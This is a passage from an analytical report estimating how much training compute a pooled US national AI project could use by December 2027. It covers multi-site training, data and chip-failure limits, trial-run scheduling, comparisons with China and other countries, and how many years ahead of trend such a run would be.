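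That would be very difficult, and some of the new chips may have to stay in storage until a data center has power for them. If half of the new chips were in storage, the pool would fall to about 47 million H100-equivalents, and a 100-day run would fall to 3.2e29 FLOP. Even if no new data center received power in 2027, the chips working at the end of 2026 could perform just over 2e29 FLOP in 100 days, as long as the project could train one model across all their sites.

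## Whether all those chips could serve one training run

A project could probably train one model across dozens of sites, but it would get less computation from each chip than Berg and Ho assume. It would also need far more text than any known run has used, and months of trial runs before the main run. With about half the chips in the country, a single run ending in December 2027 could plausibly reach about 1e29 FLOP, half of Berg and Ho's headline estimate.

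### Moving data between chips

Training proceeds in steps. In each step, the chips process a batch of text, work out how to adjust the parameters and combine their results. The next step can't begin until they have finished. Developers divide the work by giving chips different text, different layers of the model or different parts of a layer. A dense model uses all its parameters for every token, while a sparse model uses only some of them. With a sparse model, developers can also place different groups of parameters on different chips.

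Adding chips to a run of fixed length lowers utilization because each chip gets a smaller piece of the work. Multiplying two square matrices of width d takes about 2d³ operations and moves about 3d² numbers in and out of memory. If d halves, the arithmetic falls by a factor of eight, but the data movement falls by a factor of only four. Once the pieces are small enough, chips finish their arithmetic before the next numbers arrive.

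Larger batches would give each chip more to do, but beyond what researchers call the critical batch size, extra text barely improves each adjustment to the model. A larger model also needs more text and therefore more steps, so each step must take less time if the run is to end on the same date.

*Data movement limits to frontier model training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) models this problem mathematically and searches for the best way to divide up three-month runs of increasing size. The table gives the size at which utilization falls below 80% of what a single chip can sustain. NVLink is Nvidia's fast connection between chips in the same server.

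| Hardware | Dense model (FLOP) | Sparse model (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| H100s in servers of eight, on an ordinary fast network | 2e28 | 7e28 |
| The same, with all delays cut to a tenth | 1e29 | 7e28 |
| All H100s linked at NVLink speed | 4e29 | 7e29 |
| All linked at NVLink speed, with delays cut to a tenth | 5e31 | 1e32 |

Berg and Ho's 2e29 FLOP is ten times the dense threshold for H100s on an ordinary network. Chips added beyond the threshold still contribute, but utilization falls roughly in inverse proportion to the cube root or fourth root of the total number of chips. Ten times as many chips would therefore do only about five times as much work, or 1e29 FLOP. A sparse model would lose less, with the same chips performing about 1.4e29 to 1.5e29 FLOP. The absolute limit is about 2e31 FLOP. At that size, the delays in each step would make the run too long however many chips the developer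 used.

Doubling the batch size quadruples the thresholds. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's simplest calculation uses batches of 4 million tokens, about the size of GPT-3's. The Chinese company DeepSeek used up to 63 million for its V3 model, according to Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* applies a 2024 finding that batches can grow faster with the amount of training text. This raises the dense threshold from 2e28 to about 3e30 FLOP, well above what a national project would need.

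Berg and Ho's switch to FP8 would also help by doubling both the chips' speed and how many numbers their connections can carry. In Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's formula, this raises the dense threshold fourfold, to about 8e28. The real gain would be smaller because developers usually still combine the parameter adjustments in 16 bits.

Nvidia's newer NVL72 racks also link 72 chips at high speed, compared with eight in the servers that Erdil and Schneider-Joseph modeled. But each new chip also does more arithmetic, so it needs more data to keep it busy. The H100 has a slightly lower dense threshold than the older A100 because its connections improved less than its arithmetic. NVL72 racks should still raise the threshold, though probably not to the 4e29 that a single NVLink network would allow.

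Nobody has trained a model on millions of chips, so these thresholds remain theoretical. The evidence on batch size suggests that the 2024 figures were too low. Data movement alone probably wouldn't stop a run of 2e29 FLOP, but it does make 40% utilization look optimistic. Epoch AI assumes 30% for a very large run across many sites, at which Berg and Ho's 27 million H100-equivalents would perform 1.4e29 FLOP in 100 days.

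### Training across many sites

Epoch AI worked out how a developer could spread a 10 GW training run over 23 sites in the eastern United States, each near a gas plant with spare capacity. A 4,800 km fiber-optic ring would connect the sites. Together they would hold chips equivalent to about 10 million H100s, which could perform 5e28 FLOP in 100 days at 30% utilization.

Every site would keep a full copy of the model and process its own share of each batch. The sites would then combine their proposed adjustments to the model before starting the next step. Epoch AI imagined a sparse model with 72 trillion parameters, trained on 2,000 trillion tokens in batches of 1.1 billion. That run would take about 1.8 million steps, which allows 4.8 seconds for each.

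The sites must exchange one 16-bit number per parameter in each step, or about 1.15 petabits (a petabit is a million billion bits). This takes about 190 milliseconds over links of 6 petabits per second, and the signal takes another 24 milliseconds to travel the length of the ring. The exchange adds less than 5% to each step, or at most five days to the whole run. Such links would have 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a transatlantic cable, but Epoch AI estimated that the network would cost $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centers.

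A run of 2e29 FLOP would be harder to split between sites. With Epoch AI's settings, the model would have about 150 trillion parameters and each training step would take 3.3 seconds. Epoch AI's 2024 report used 11,000 km as a high estimate for the length of a loop connecting the country's major data centers. A signal would travel around it in 55 milliseconds. On such a loop, with links of 6 petabits per second, exchanging data between sites would lengthen the run by up to 14%. Keeping the delay to 5% would require about 21 petabits per second, slightly more than the 4 to 20 that Epoch AI thought achievable by 2030. At Epoch AI's unit prices, a network this fast for 50 sites would cost about $2 billion.

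Time is a bigger obstacle than cost. A developer has to get permits in several states before laying new fiber, and a project approved in January 2027 would have less than nine months. It would depend mostly on networks companies had already built. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) reports that Microsoft, Google and others are building large data centers that connect to one another. But a pooled run would also need fast links between rival companies' sites, which they have had little reason to build.

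Companies have already used the basic method on a smaller scale. Google trained Gemini 2.5 across several nearby buildings, and in May 2025 Nvidia tested training a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centers 1,000 km apart. Both cases support Epoch AI's view that distance is manageable, but neither involved close to 50 sites.

The project could also have sites communicate less often. In DiLoCo, a method from Google researchers, each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps and then sends only the overall change. A central program averages the changes and updates every copy with the result. If the sites exchange results every 100 steps instead of after every step, they send about a hundredth as much data.

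The tests of this method are still tiny compared with a national run. *Accelerating Sharded Data Parallelism at Scale with Federated Learning* (2026) describes DiLoCo experiments with models of 60 to 400 million parameters, and a similar system, Photon, that trained models of up to 7 billion parameters at five sites on different continents, with at most two H100s per site. A later version of DiLoCo trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions over links of only 2 to 5 gigabits per second, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). A dense model trained with 2e29 FLOP would be more than 3,000 times larger than that 12-billion-parameter model.

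Less frequent communication can also make the model worse, because the copies drift apart between exchanges. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) describes this loss of quality as a tradeoff for DiLoCo's reduced communication, but also cites evidence that the method can match ordinary training for the same compute. A project that depended on DiLoCo would have to test in its own trial runs whether that still holds for much larger models.

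### Keeping the run going when chips fail

Larger training runs have more frequent chip failures because they use more chips. If each chip fails once a year on average, a run on 2.4 million chips has a failure every 13 seconds. In an ordinary run, all the chips depend on one another, so one failure can stop them all.

A Google team simulated this problem in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026). With 2.4 million chips, an ordinary run spent only 18% of its time on useful work. Letting the run continue without the failed group of chips raised this to 40%, but the system still lost time with each reconfiguration. When the team divided the chips into 16 groups that trained separately and exchanged results in the background, useful work rose to 86%.

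Berg and Ho's 27 million H100-equivalents would be about 11 million chips if all were Nvidia GB200s, and one would fail every three seconds. The Google team's rule of thumb implies that dividing the chips into about 70 separate groups would keep useful work near 88%. The team didn't test that many groups, and its real training experiments used thousands of chips rather than millions. Still, the results suggest that a national project would have to run its data centers as semi-independent groups even with perfect links between them.

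This arrangement would also make it easier to combine different kinds of chips. Google's system lets groups work at different speeds and gives more weight to those that have processed more text. A project could therefore use Nvidia's chips in some groups and Google's in others, although its engineers would have to make the same model train reliably on both.

### Finding enough text

A run of 2e29 FLOP needs a huge amount of training data. In 2022, researchers at Google DeepMind found that a developer gets the best result from a given amount of compute by using about 20 tokens per parameter. People call this the Chinchilla rule, after the model that demonstrated it. Training compute is about 6 × parameters × tokens, so the rule gives:

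6 × N × 20N = 2e29, and therefore N ≈ 41 trillion parameters

The model would need about 820 trillion tokens. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the indexed web holds about 500 trillion tokens of text, not counting duplicates. Epoch's low estimate of 100 trillion counts only text in existing collections, and its high estimate of 3,000 trillion includes private data. The largest training sets that developers had disclosed by spring 2025 were 40 trillion tokens for Meta's Llama 4 Scout and 36 trillion for Alibaba's Qwen 3.

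Developers may need more text than the Chinchilla rule implies. In *Slowdown After 2028*, Nesov (2025) notes that Meta found 40 tokens per parameter to be best for Llama 3.1 405B. He also cites research showing that sparse models need three to six times as many tokens per active parameter as dense ones. The next table applies these ratios to a run of 2e29 FLOP. The last two columns show how many times the developer would have to train on the same text.

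| Model | Tokens per active parameter | Active parameters | Tokens needed | Passes over 500 trillion | Passes over 100 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, Chinchilla rule | 20 | 41 trillion | 820 trillion | 1.6 | 8 |
| Dense, Meta's ratio | 40 | 29 trillion | 1,150 trillion | 2.3 | 12 |
| Sparse, one-eighth active | 120 | 17 trillion | 2,000 trillion | 4 | 20 |
| Sparse, 1/32 active | 240 | 12 trillion | 2,800 trillion | 6 | 28 |

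Repeating data can fill part of the gap. According to Nesov, a 2023 study found that training on the same text about five times works nearly as well as training on five times as much new text, and that repeating it up to 15 times still helps somewhat. About 160 trillion distinct tokens could therefore be enough for a dense model. One reader of Nesov's post pointed out that the study used sets of less than a trillion tokens. The reader argued that repeating much larger collections may help less, because they already contain the same facts many times in different words.

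Much of the web is also poor training material. Filtering for FineWeb, a public collection of web text, removed about 85% of the tokens. The same filtering would shrink 500 trillion tokens to 75 trillion, and even a dense model trained by the Chinchilla rule would then need 11 passes over the data. Epoch AI estimated that images and video could add the equivalent of about 400 trillion tokens, but it isn't clear how much they would improve a model's skill with language.

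A developer can also have an existing model write new training text, called synthetic data. This works best where a program can check the answers, as in mathematics and programming. Epoch AI roughly estimates that generating good synthetic data for a whole run would take about as much compute as training on it, so a project with 2e29 FLOP would have about 1e29 left for training. Training on too much machine-written text can also make models worse, so developers would have to watch for this in trial runs.

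Reinforcement learning, the kind of post-training in which a model attempts tasks and learns from the results, needs less text but a large supply of tasks whose results a program can check. If a national project gave post-training 90% of its compute, as Dean expects the leading company to do in 2027, it would spend 2e28 FLOP on pre-training. By the Chinchilla rule, that compute would train a model with 13 trillion parameters on 260 trillion tokens, which a developer could supply by going through 52 trillion tokens five times.

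The text requirement therefore doesn't rule out 2e29 FLOP, but it makes a run of pre-training alone unattractive. Most of the compute would probably go into synthetic data and reinforcement learning. Epoch AI expects the same of its 10 GW run and treats pre-training alone as the hardest case for linking the sites.

### How long the run could last

Some evidence on recent run lengths doesn't support the two-month figure in *AI in 2030*. Epoch AI estimates from 38 large language models that training time has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020. In another report, Epoch AI found that many runs already last more than 100 days, and it expects growth in training time to slow to 10 to 20% a year through 2030. A 100-day run would therefore be fairly ordinary.

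The gains from waiting for better chips and methods also put an economic limit on run length. Suppose that chips improve 1.35 times a year for the same money and that better algorithms cut the compute needed by a factor of three each year. Together they make each dollar about four times as useful after a year. For a fixed finishing date, the best run length is then:

12 months ÷ ln(3 × 1.35) ≈ 8.6 months

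This matches Epoch AI's median estimate of the longest worthwhile run, which has a 90% interval of 6 to 14 months. The formula assumes the developer keeps the same methods throughout the run.

If a national project could use only the chips in place at the start, the best length for a training run would fall to about six months, because the country's stock of chips grows 2.5-fold a year. Epoch AI thinks developers can add chips partway through with enough engineering work, which would favor an earlier start. Either way, a 100-day run is well within the economic limit, and a project that begins in 2027 is limited more by how soon it can be ready.

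### Trial runs and the calendar to December 2027

Developers prepare for a large run by training a series of smaller models, each larger than the last. These trials show whether results improve as predicted and reveal problems that appear only at scale, such as a setting that makes training unstable or a network fault that rarely occurs on a thousand chips but occurs constantly on a million. Each trial takes time, and engineers need its results before they can design the next one.

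The GPT-4.5 delays mentioned above came with a fairly modest increase in scale. Nesov estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 with about 3e26 FLOP, or 14 times as much as GPT-4. A national run of 2e29 FLOP would use nearly 700 times as much compute as GPT-4.5.

To finish by December 31, 2027, a 100-day run has to start by about September 22. The calendar below works backward from that date and assumes two trial runs, each a tenth the size of the run that follows it. Its dates are illustrative because Berg and Ho don't give a schedule.

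| Date in 2027 | What the project has to do |
|---|---|
| January | Get approval and access to the first chips |
| February and March | Choose a model design, collect training data and prepare the software |
| April | Run a trial of 2e27 FLOP, about 29 days on 1 million H100-equivalents |
| May | Study the results and correct the design |
| June | Run a trial of 2e28 FLOP, about 24 days on 12 million H100-equivalents |
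| July and August | Fix problems, connect the remaining sites and rehearse on all of them |
| Early September | Finish installing and testing the last chips |
| September 22 | Start the full run |
| December 31 | Finish the full run |

This schedule is very tight. The April trial alone would use four times as much compute as Grok 4, and the project would have to start it within three months of approval. The June trial would need about a quarter of the country's chips. If it failed, fixing the fault and repeating the trial would take most of the summer, and the full run would be the first test on all the sites together.

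Companies may do some of this work before a national project exists. A lab that finishes a 1e28 FLOP run by early 2027 could supply tested software and a model design, and the project could then skip the April trial. Companies disclose so little about their runs that outsiders can't tell how likely this is.

The project could also gain time for testing by shortening the run. A 60-day run would start on November 2, almost six weeks later than a 100-day run, and could use chips that arrived in the meantime. On the central projection above, all the chips in the United States could then perform about 2.9e29 FLOP at 40% utilization, compared with 4.3e29 in 100 days. Giving up a third of the compute for almost six more weeks of testing might well be worthwhile, because a fault in the full run could waste all the compute.

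Even if the project stayed on schedule, it wouldn't have a finished product on December 31. If the run were mainly pre-training, the model would still need post-training and safety tests, so people would start using it in 2028.

### How much of the pool one run could use

Epoch AI's 2024 figure for the largest training run, 26% of AI capacity, is about ten times the share such a run uses in practice. It multiplies two guesses, that one company would hold 33% of the capacity and that it would put 80% of its share into the run. Pooling chips across companies changes only the first number. The 80% comes from a rule of thumb that a lab should spend similar amounts on training and on serving customers, so a developer whose training compute grows fourfold a year needs most of its chips for the next model.

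If the project controlled half the projected US stock in late September 2027, it would have 31 million H100-equivalents. At 30% utilization, a 100-day training run would use 1.3e29 FLOP on 80% of those chips, 8e28 on half of them, and 3.2e28 on the 20% that Dean expects the leading company to devote to training. A run of 2e29 FLOP in the same time would take 39 million H100-equivalents, or 62% of all the chips in the country, not counting any chips for experiments.

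The project would have good reasons to keep some chips for other work. Researchers need to run experiments to find better methods, and they can't wait until January to do it. Several runs of 2e28 FLOP would also let the project compare designs instead of committing to one for a single run of 2e29. The best argument for the larger run is that some abilities may appear only at that scale, and the project can't find out from smaller trials whether they will.

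Reinforcement learning could use most of the chips to train one model without linking them all closely. Sites that only generate attempts need an updated copy of the model from time to time. For a model with 13 trillion parameters stored in 8 bits, a link of 1 terabit per second could deliver the copy in under two minutes. The project could train the model from its June trial further in this way from September to December. With half the country's chips and Dean's 20% utilization for post-training, this would add about 1.1e29 FLOP.

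It is less certain that this much reinforcement learning would be worth the compute. Nesov cites a 2025 study that gave models many attempts at each problem and counted a success if any attempt was right. Models with extra reinforcement learning did better than the original models when given a few attempts, but the original models overtook them somewhere between 8 and 400 attempts, depending on the test. This suggested that the training made existing abilities more reliable without adding new ones. The study covered short academic training runs, so it is weak evidence about runs thousands of times larger. A project that planned to use most of its compute this way would still want to see gains continue in its own trials before September.

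## What China and other countries could build

China could do a training run of about 2.4e28 FLOP by the end of 2027 if it pooled every AI chip it is likely to have. That is more than 1,000 times GPT-4's training compute, but about one-eighteenth of the US figure from the same calculation. All other countries together should have over four times as many chips as China, though American companies own many of them.

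The table uses Berg and Ho's settings of a 100-day training run, 40% utilization and FP8 precision. The run sizes were calculated for this report from estimated or planned chip counts and are not published forecasts.

| Pool of chips | H100-equivalents | Run on all chips (FLOP) | Relative to GPT-4 | Run on half the chips (FLOP) | Relative to GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, September 2027 | 62 million | 4.3e29 | 20,000 times | 2.2e29 | 10,000 times |
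| All countries except the US and China, September 2027 | 16 million | 1.1e29 | 5,200 times | 5.4e28 | 2,600 times |
| China, September 2027 | 3.5 million | 2.4e28 | 1,200 times | 1.2e28 | 580 times |
| Stargate UAE, January 2028 | 2.0 million | 1.4e28 | 660 times | 6.9e27 | 330 times |
| Five planned EU "gigafactories", date uncertain | 1.25 million | 8.6e27 | 410 times | 4.3e27 | 210 times |
| Sines, Portugal, September 2027 | 0.47 million | 3.2e27 | 150 times | 1.6e27 | 77 times |

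### How many chips China has

Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, or about 1 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents that chipmakers had sold. This excludes smuggled chips, for which Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median of 660,000 H100-equivalents (90% interval 290,000 to 1.6 million). Smuggled chips would then be roughly a third of China's total of about 2 million, which is slightly more than the 1.74 million that OpenAI alone could use at the time. Customs records give a similar total, with about 10% of AI compute since 2022 ending up in China, including chips made there, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.

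Outside estimates may undercount China's hardware. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its figures for Chinese AI clusters as lower bounds, because they cover only verified systems and China discloses little. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) gave China a larger share, 15%, but only of the machines in its dataset.

Most of China's new domestic supply of AI chips comes from Huawei. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 H100s, while Nvidia makes the equivalent of 23 million H100s. Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950, does arithmetic about half as fast as the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. US export controls keep the most advanced chipmaking machines out of China, so Huawei's manufacturer, SMIC, fits half as many transistors into a given area as TSMC does for Nvidia's Rubin chips.

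Memory limits how many chips Huawei can make. Chinese firms stockpiled more than 10 million stacks of foreign high-bandwidth memory before the US restricted exports in December 2024, and Epoch AI expects that stockpile to run out in 2026. Only about 240,000 of Huawei's 1.5 million chips for the year use Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory. Half of the 1.5 million use a slower type of memory that is easier to get. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei would take until 2028 to reach about 1 million H100-equivalents a year if it had to rely on Chinese high-bandwidth memory alone.

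The table assumes that Huawei keeps up its 2026 rate through September 2027, which would add 1.5 million H100-equivalents to the 2 million from 2025. That rate is optimistic, given the memory shortage, but the table also leaves out other Chinese chip designers, such as Cambricon and Alibaba, and any new imports. If the true total were twice as large, China could reach 4.8e28 FLOP, which is still a ninth of the US figure.

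### China's largest sites

Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, had about 81,000 H100-equivalents in November 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026). Epoch AI put that at 7% of Colossus 2's computing power in early November. The share was closer to 5% by the end of the month because Colossus 2 had grown.

Alibaba's site at Zhangbei has had about 130,000 H100-equivalents since January 2026, according to Epoch AI's data. A 100-day run there could reach 9e26 FLOP, nearly twice Grok 4's training compute, and one at Horinger could reach 5.6e26 FLOP. Epoch AI expects Horinger to have 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028, so a Chinese national run would have to link dozens of sites, as an American one would. Using 3.5 million H100-equivalents would take 27 sites the size of Zhangbei.

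### Could electricity and state direction make up for the chips?

China has an advantage in electricity. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) compares China with the G7 and its partners at each layer of the AI industry and puts China ahead in energy. This matters because Chinese chips need so much electricity. Horinger uses about 2,100 watts per H100-equivalent, two and a half times as much as Colossus 2. At that rate, all 3.5 million H100-equivalents would need about 7.4 GW, well under 1% of China's generating capacity.

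The Chinese government could also pool chips more easily than the US government. It already directs where companies build data centers. *More Than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025) describes China's "East Data, West Compute" program, which aimed to raise national computing capacity to 300 exaFLOP/s in 2025 (an exaFLOP/s is a billion billion operations a second). That target is for 32-bit arithmetic, so it is hard to convert precisely into H100-equivalents. With this much influence over companies, the Chinese government might get all of their chips while the US government was still in court trying to get half of the chips American companies own.

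But even then the US run would be nine times larger. The US project could match China's entire pool with about 6% of the chips in the United States. Cheap electricity lets China run inefficient chips at an acceptable cost, and the state can direct more of them into one run, but neither increases the number of chips Huawei can make by September 2027.

Huawei's best way to make up for its weaker chips is to connect more of them. It plans to ship systems that link 8,192 chips at high speed, compared with 72 in one of Nvidia's racks. These counts aren't directly comparable, because every chip in Nvidia's rack can exchange data with the others at full speed, while distant chips in Huawei's system share connections that may be congested. Epoch AI thinks good engineering could narrow this gap in practice, but Huawei hasn't published the measurements needed to check.

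The software for Chinese chips is also behind. When the Chinese company DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but they couldn't complete a run and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* predicts that Chinese developers will prefer Western chips for at least the next few years, though they can train on Chinese ones at a higher cost. If these problems held utilization across the Chinese pool to 20%, the national training run would shrink to 1.2e28 FLOP.

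China's chances look better after 2030. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix* expects China to be well behind in 2027 but gives it a serious chance of overtaking the United States after 2030, when China might have its own advanced chipmaking machines and American companies might be short of power. In Epoch AI's optimistic scenario for Chinese memory, Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030. That would be a huge increase for Huawei, but the total would still be below Nvidia's output in 2026.

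The gap in results so far is also smaller than the gap in compute. Goujon and colleagues consider the G7 and its partners dominant in chips and cloud computing, but rate the two sides as equal in AI models. Chinese developers have evidently done a lot with limited hardware, but that doesn't show they could match a rival whose largest training run had grown several hundredfold.

### The Gulf

Stargate UAE is the largest site planned outside the United States in Epoch AI's data. The Emirati company G42 owns it, and OpenAI will use it. It should have about 250,000 H100-equivalents in December 2026 and 2 million in January 2028, which is as many as all of China had at the end of 2025. The full site will be finished too late for a run that ends in December 2027, but it could complete a 1.4e28 FLOP run by April 2028.

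The UAE and OpenAI would each control only part of such a run. G42 owns the chips and the UAE controls the land and electricity, while OpenAI has the models and engineers. The United States decides whether Nvidia can export the chips, and it could withhold replacements and later generations if the UAE broke its terms. That threat gives it strong leverage over a country that wants to keep expanding for ten years, but less over one that already has 2 million chips and needs them for 100 days. To carry out a frontier run without OpenAI, the UAE would still have to find people who could design and manage it.

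A US national project would probably treat the site as part of its own pool, and would then depend on a region where a war was fought in 2026. Epoch AI wrote in April that a long crisis in the Strait of Hormuz could slow data center construction and disrupt Gulf investment in AI, but probably wouldn't derail the worldwide buildout.

### Europe, the United Kingdom, Japan and India

Governments outside the United States and China have built very little AI compute of their own. Germany's JUPITER supercomputer has about 24,000 H100-generation Nvidia chips, Britain's Isambard-AI has about 5,400, and Japan's ABCI 3.0 has about 6,100. India's national AI program had signed up about 38,000 chips of various kinds by the end of 2025, mostly from private providers. If each chip counts as one H100-equivalent, the four together have about 74,000, slightly fewer than Horinger. In 100 days, they could match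 the compute used to train Grok 4.

Their planned systems are larger but will probably come too late for a 2027 project. In April 2025 the European Commission proposed up to five AI "gigafactories" with about 100,000 advanced chips each. With chips like Nvidia's GB200, the five together would have about 1.25 million H100-equivalents. The Commission hadn't chosen the sites by the end of 2025, so few if any of the chips are likely to be running by September 2027. Britain plans to expand its public AI computing twentyfold by 2030, which would give it roughly 110,000 H100-equivalents.

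Private sites in Europe are growing faster. The data center at Sines, in Portugal, should grow from 32,000 H100-equivalents in April 2026 to 470,000 in September 2027, more than the four public systems combined. The British company Nscale owns the chips and Microsoft uses them, so a European government that wanted the chips would first have to break Microsoft's contract.

If the United States keeps 72% of the world's AI compute and China's share stays near 10%, the remaining 18% will be about 16 million H100-equivalents in September 2027. A project that pooled half of them could train a model with 5.4e28 FLOP, more than 100 times the compute used for Grok 4 and more than any known training run. But that would be less than half of what OpenAI could use with the 20 million H100-equivalents it might have by the end of 2027, and a quarter of what a US project could use with half of America's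 chips. Pooling the chips would also require dozens of governments to agree to take over data centers that often belong to American companies.

Joining the United States would be much easier than competing with it. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes that the US, its allies and private companies carry out the largest training runs together. Allies would join partly to get access to advanced chips, and Belfield argues that the partnership would be more legitimate and less prone to misuse than a project led by one country or company. By the estimate above, adding every chip outside the US and China would enlarge the American pool by about a quarter. Allies would therefore mainly contribute political support and parts of the supply chain, such as memory from South Korea and ASML's machines from the Netherlands. Belfield expects such institutions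 to take years or decades to build, starting with a pilot project, so the partnership is not realistic for 2027.

### What could change the ranking

American export policy would affect China's position more than anything else. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* concludes that if Nvidia sold China three million H200 chips in 2026, those chips would provide more computing power than China could produce itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. An H200 has more memory than an H100 but does arithmetic at the same speed, so the sale would add the equivalent of three million H100s and nearly double China's pool of computing power.

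| Change to China's supply | Added H100-equivalents | Largest Chinese run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| None | none | 2.4e28 |
| Rent a site the size of Nusajaya, Malaysia | 0.5 million | 2.8e28 |
| Smuggling through 2025 at the top of Epoch AI's range | 0.9 million | 3.1e28 |
| Buy three million H200s | 3 million | 4.5e28 |
| All of these | 4.4 million | 5.5e28 |

Even with all of these changes, China would remain far behind the United States, but it would overtake a half-pooled effort by all the remaining countries.

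Smuggling is hard to measure because successful smugglers leave little evidence. Epoch AI found one sign of it in trade records. China reported importing $3.8 billion of servers from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia reported exporting only $0.6 billion to China. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, also found Chinese universities and research institutions buying restricted Nvidia chips through uncredentialed companies. It documented only 56 chips bought this way, so the purchases are evidence that this route exists but add almost nothing to the total.

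Chinese companies can also rent chips abroad. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that Alibaba and ByteDance have trained models on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia, and that Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese cloud provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200s. These rentals were legal under US law in May 2026. Epoch AI expected DayOne's Nusajaya site in Malaysia to reach 490,000 H100-equivalents in October 2026, six times as many as Horinger, but doesn't name the site's user.

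The House passed a bill to restrict these rentals, the Remote Access Security Act, by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026, according to Introl's *Remote Access Security Act*. Wing's *China's Open-Weight Takeover*, a venture investor's analysis, says that US regulators extended licensing in May to purchases by Chinese-owned companies anywhere in the world. That would make it harder to buy new chips for foreign data centers but would not end existing rentals. But in a race between national projects, China could hardly count on rented chips, because the host country or the cloud provider could cut off access in the middle of a training run.

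### How rivals might respond

A US project that took over half the country's AI chips would be impossible to hide, and China would have months to respond before the training run began. In *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner expects the Chinese government to have started a formidable effort of its own by then. Pooling China's chips would be an obvious first step, but it would still leave the country so far behind that its leaders might look for a response that didn't depend on having as many chips as the US.

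Stealing the finished model would be the cheapest option. A model with 13 trillion parameters, stored at 8 bits each, takes up 13 terabytes, which fits on a single large drive. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) judges that Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated every leading American lab, though outsiders can't easily check that claim. A merged project would concentrate the most valuable secrets in one organization, and spreading the training over dozens of sites would give spies and saboteurs more targets. China would also need chips to use a stolen model, and with a much smaller stock, it could run far fewer copies than the United States.

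China could also slow the project. Goujon and colleagues rate China as dominant in critical raw materials, and it could restrict exports of the ones that chipmakers and power-equipment manufacturers need. A blockade of Taiwan would do far more damage, but it would also hurt China. Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as the United States. That gives Beijing an economic reason to avoid a blockade, though it might matter less to leaders who believed, as Aschenbrenner does, that the winner of the AI race would gain a decisive military advantage.

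Allies would also object if Washington used priority orders to divert new American-designed chips to its own project, because sites such as Sines and Stargate UAE could lose expected deliveries. Their governments would then have more reason to pay for independent chips and data centers, or to demand a share in the American project.

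## How many years ahead of trend such a run would be

A run of 2e29 FLOP at the end of 2027 would be about 1.6 years ahead of trend if the largest runs otherwise grow fourfold a year, and one year ahead if they grow fivefold. A lead of two years, the figure Berg and Ho give, would require a slower trend or a larger run. Public evidence from 2025 and 2026 suggests that private runs have grown more slowly than fourfold a year, which would lengthen the lead. But companies have bought enough chips to catch up quickly if they choose to.

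### Turning a larger run into years

"Years ahead of trend" means the time between the date when the project finishes its run and the date when the largest runs would have reached that size without a project. Suppose the project's run is k times as large as the largest run expected on the same date, and the largest runs grow by a factor of g each year. Then:

years ahead = ln k ÷ ln g

The formula uses natural logarithms (ln) to count the years of ordinary growth needed to multiply compute by k. If runs grow fourfold a year, for example, a run 16 times larger than expected is two years ahead, because 4 × 4 = 16. At that rate, compute doubles every six months, so a factor-of-two error in the size of the project's run changes the lead by half a year.

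The run has to be compared with the largest one expected at the end of 2027, not the largest known today. Berg and Ho's 2e29 FLOP is 500 times their figure for Grok 3. At fourfold growth a year, training runs would take 4.5 years to grow that much, but nearly three of those years will have passed by the end of 2027.

The result is a lead in compute, which isn't the same as a lead in AI capabilities.

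### The lead from Grok 3's starting point

The trend here starts from Grok 3, which was released in February 2025, used about 4e26 FLOP, and was the largest known run when Berg and Ho wrote. At fourfold annual growth, the trend reaches 2e29 FLOP in about August 2029, so a run of that size at the end of 2027 would be 1.6 years ahead. At fivefold growth, the trend reaches that size around the end of 2028, and the lead would be one year.

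The formula gives the same answers. Fourfold growth leads to a largest run of about 2.1e28 FLOP at the end of 2027, so k is about 9. Fivefold growth leads to 4.1e28 FLOP, so k is about 5.

The table repeats the calculation for other runs and growth rates. Epoch AI's 90% interval for the growth rate is four- to sixfold a year. The 3.2-fold column is a slower case, in which training runs stop getting longer.

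| Run finished at the end of 2027 | 3.2-fold growth | 4-fold | 5-fold | 6-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1e29 FLOP (plausible with half the country's chips) | 1.9 years | 1.1 years | 0.6 years | 0.2 years |
| 1.2e29 FLOP (budget calculation) | 2.0 years | 1.2 years | 0.7 years | 0.3 years |
| 2e29 FLOP (headline estimate) | 2.5 years | 1.6 years | 1.0 year | 0.6 years |
| 4.3e29 FLOP (every chip in the country) | 3.1 years | 2.2 years | 1.5 years | 1.0 year |

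The growth rate affects the lead about as much as the size of the run does. The headline lead falls by a year if growth is sixfold a year instead of fourfold, or if the run is cut to about a quarter of its size.

Analysts date private runs by when the developer releases the model, while Berg and Ho date the project's run by when the computation ends. If the project needed six months of post-training and safety tests before release, its lead at fourfold growth would fall from 1.6 years to 1.1.

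### Where the "two years" comes from

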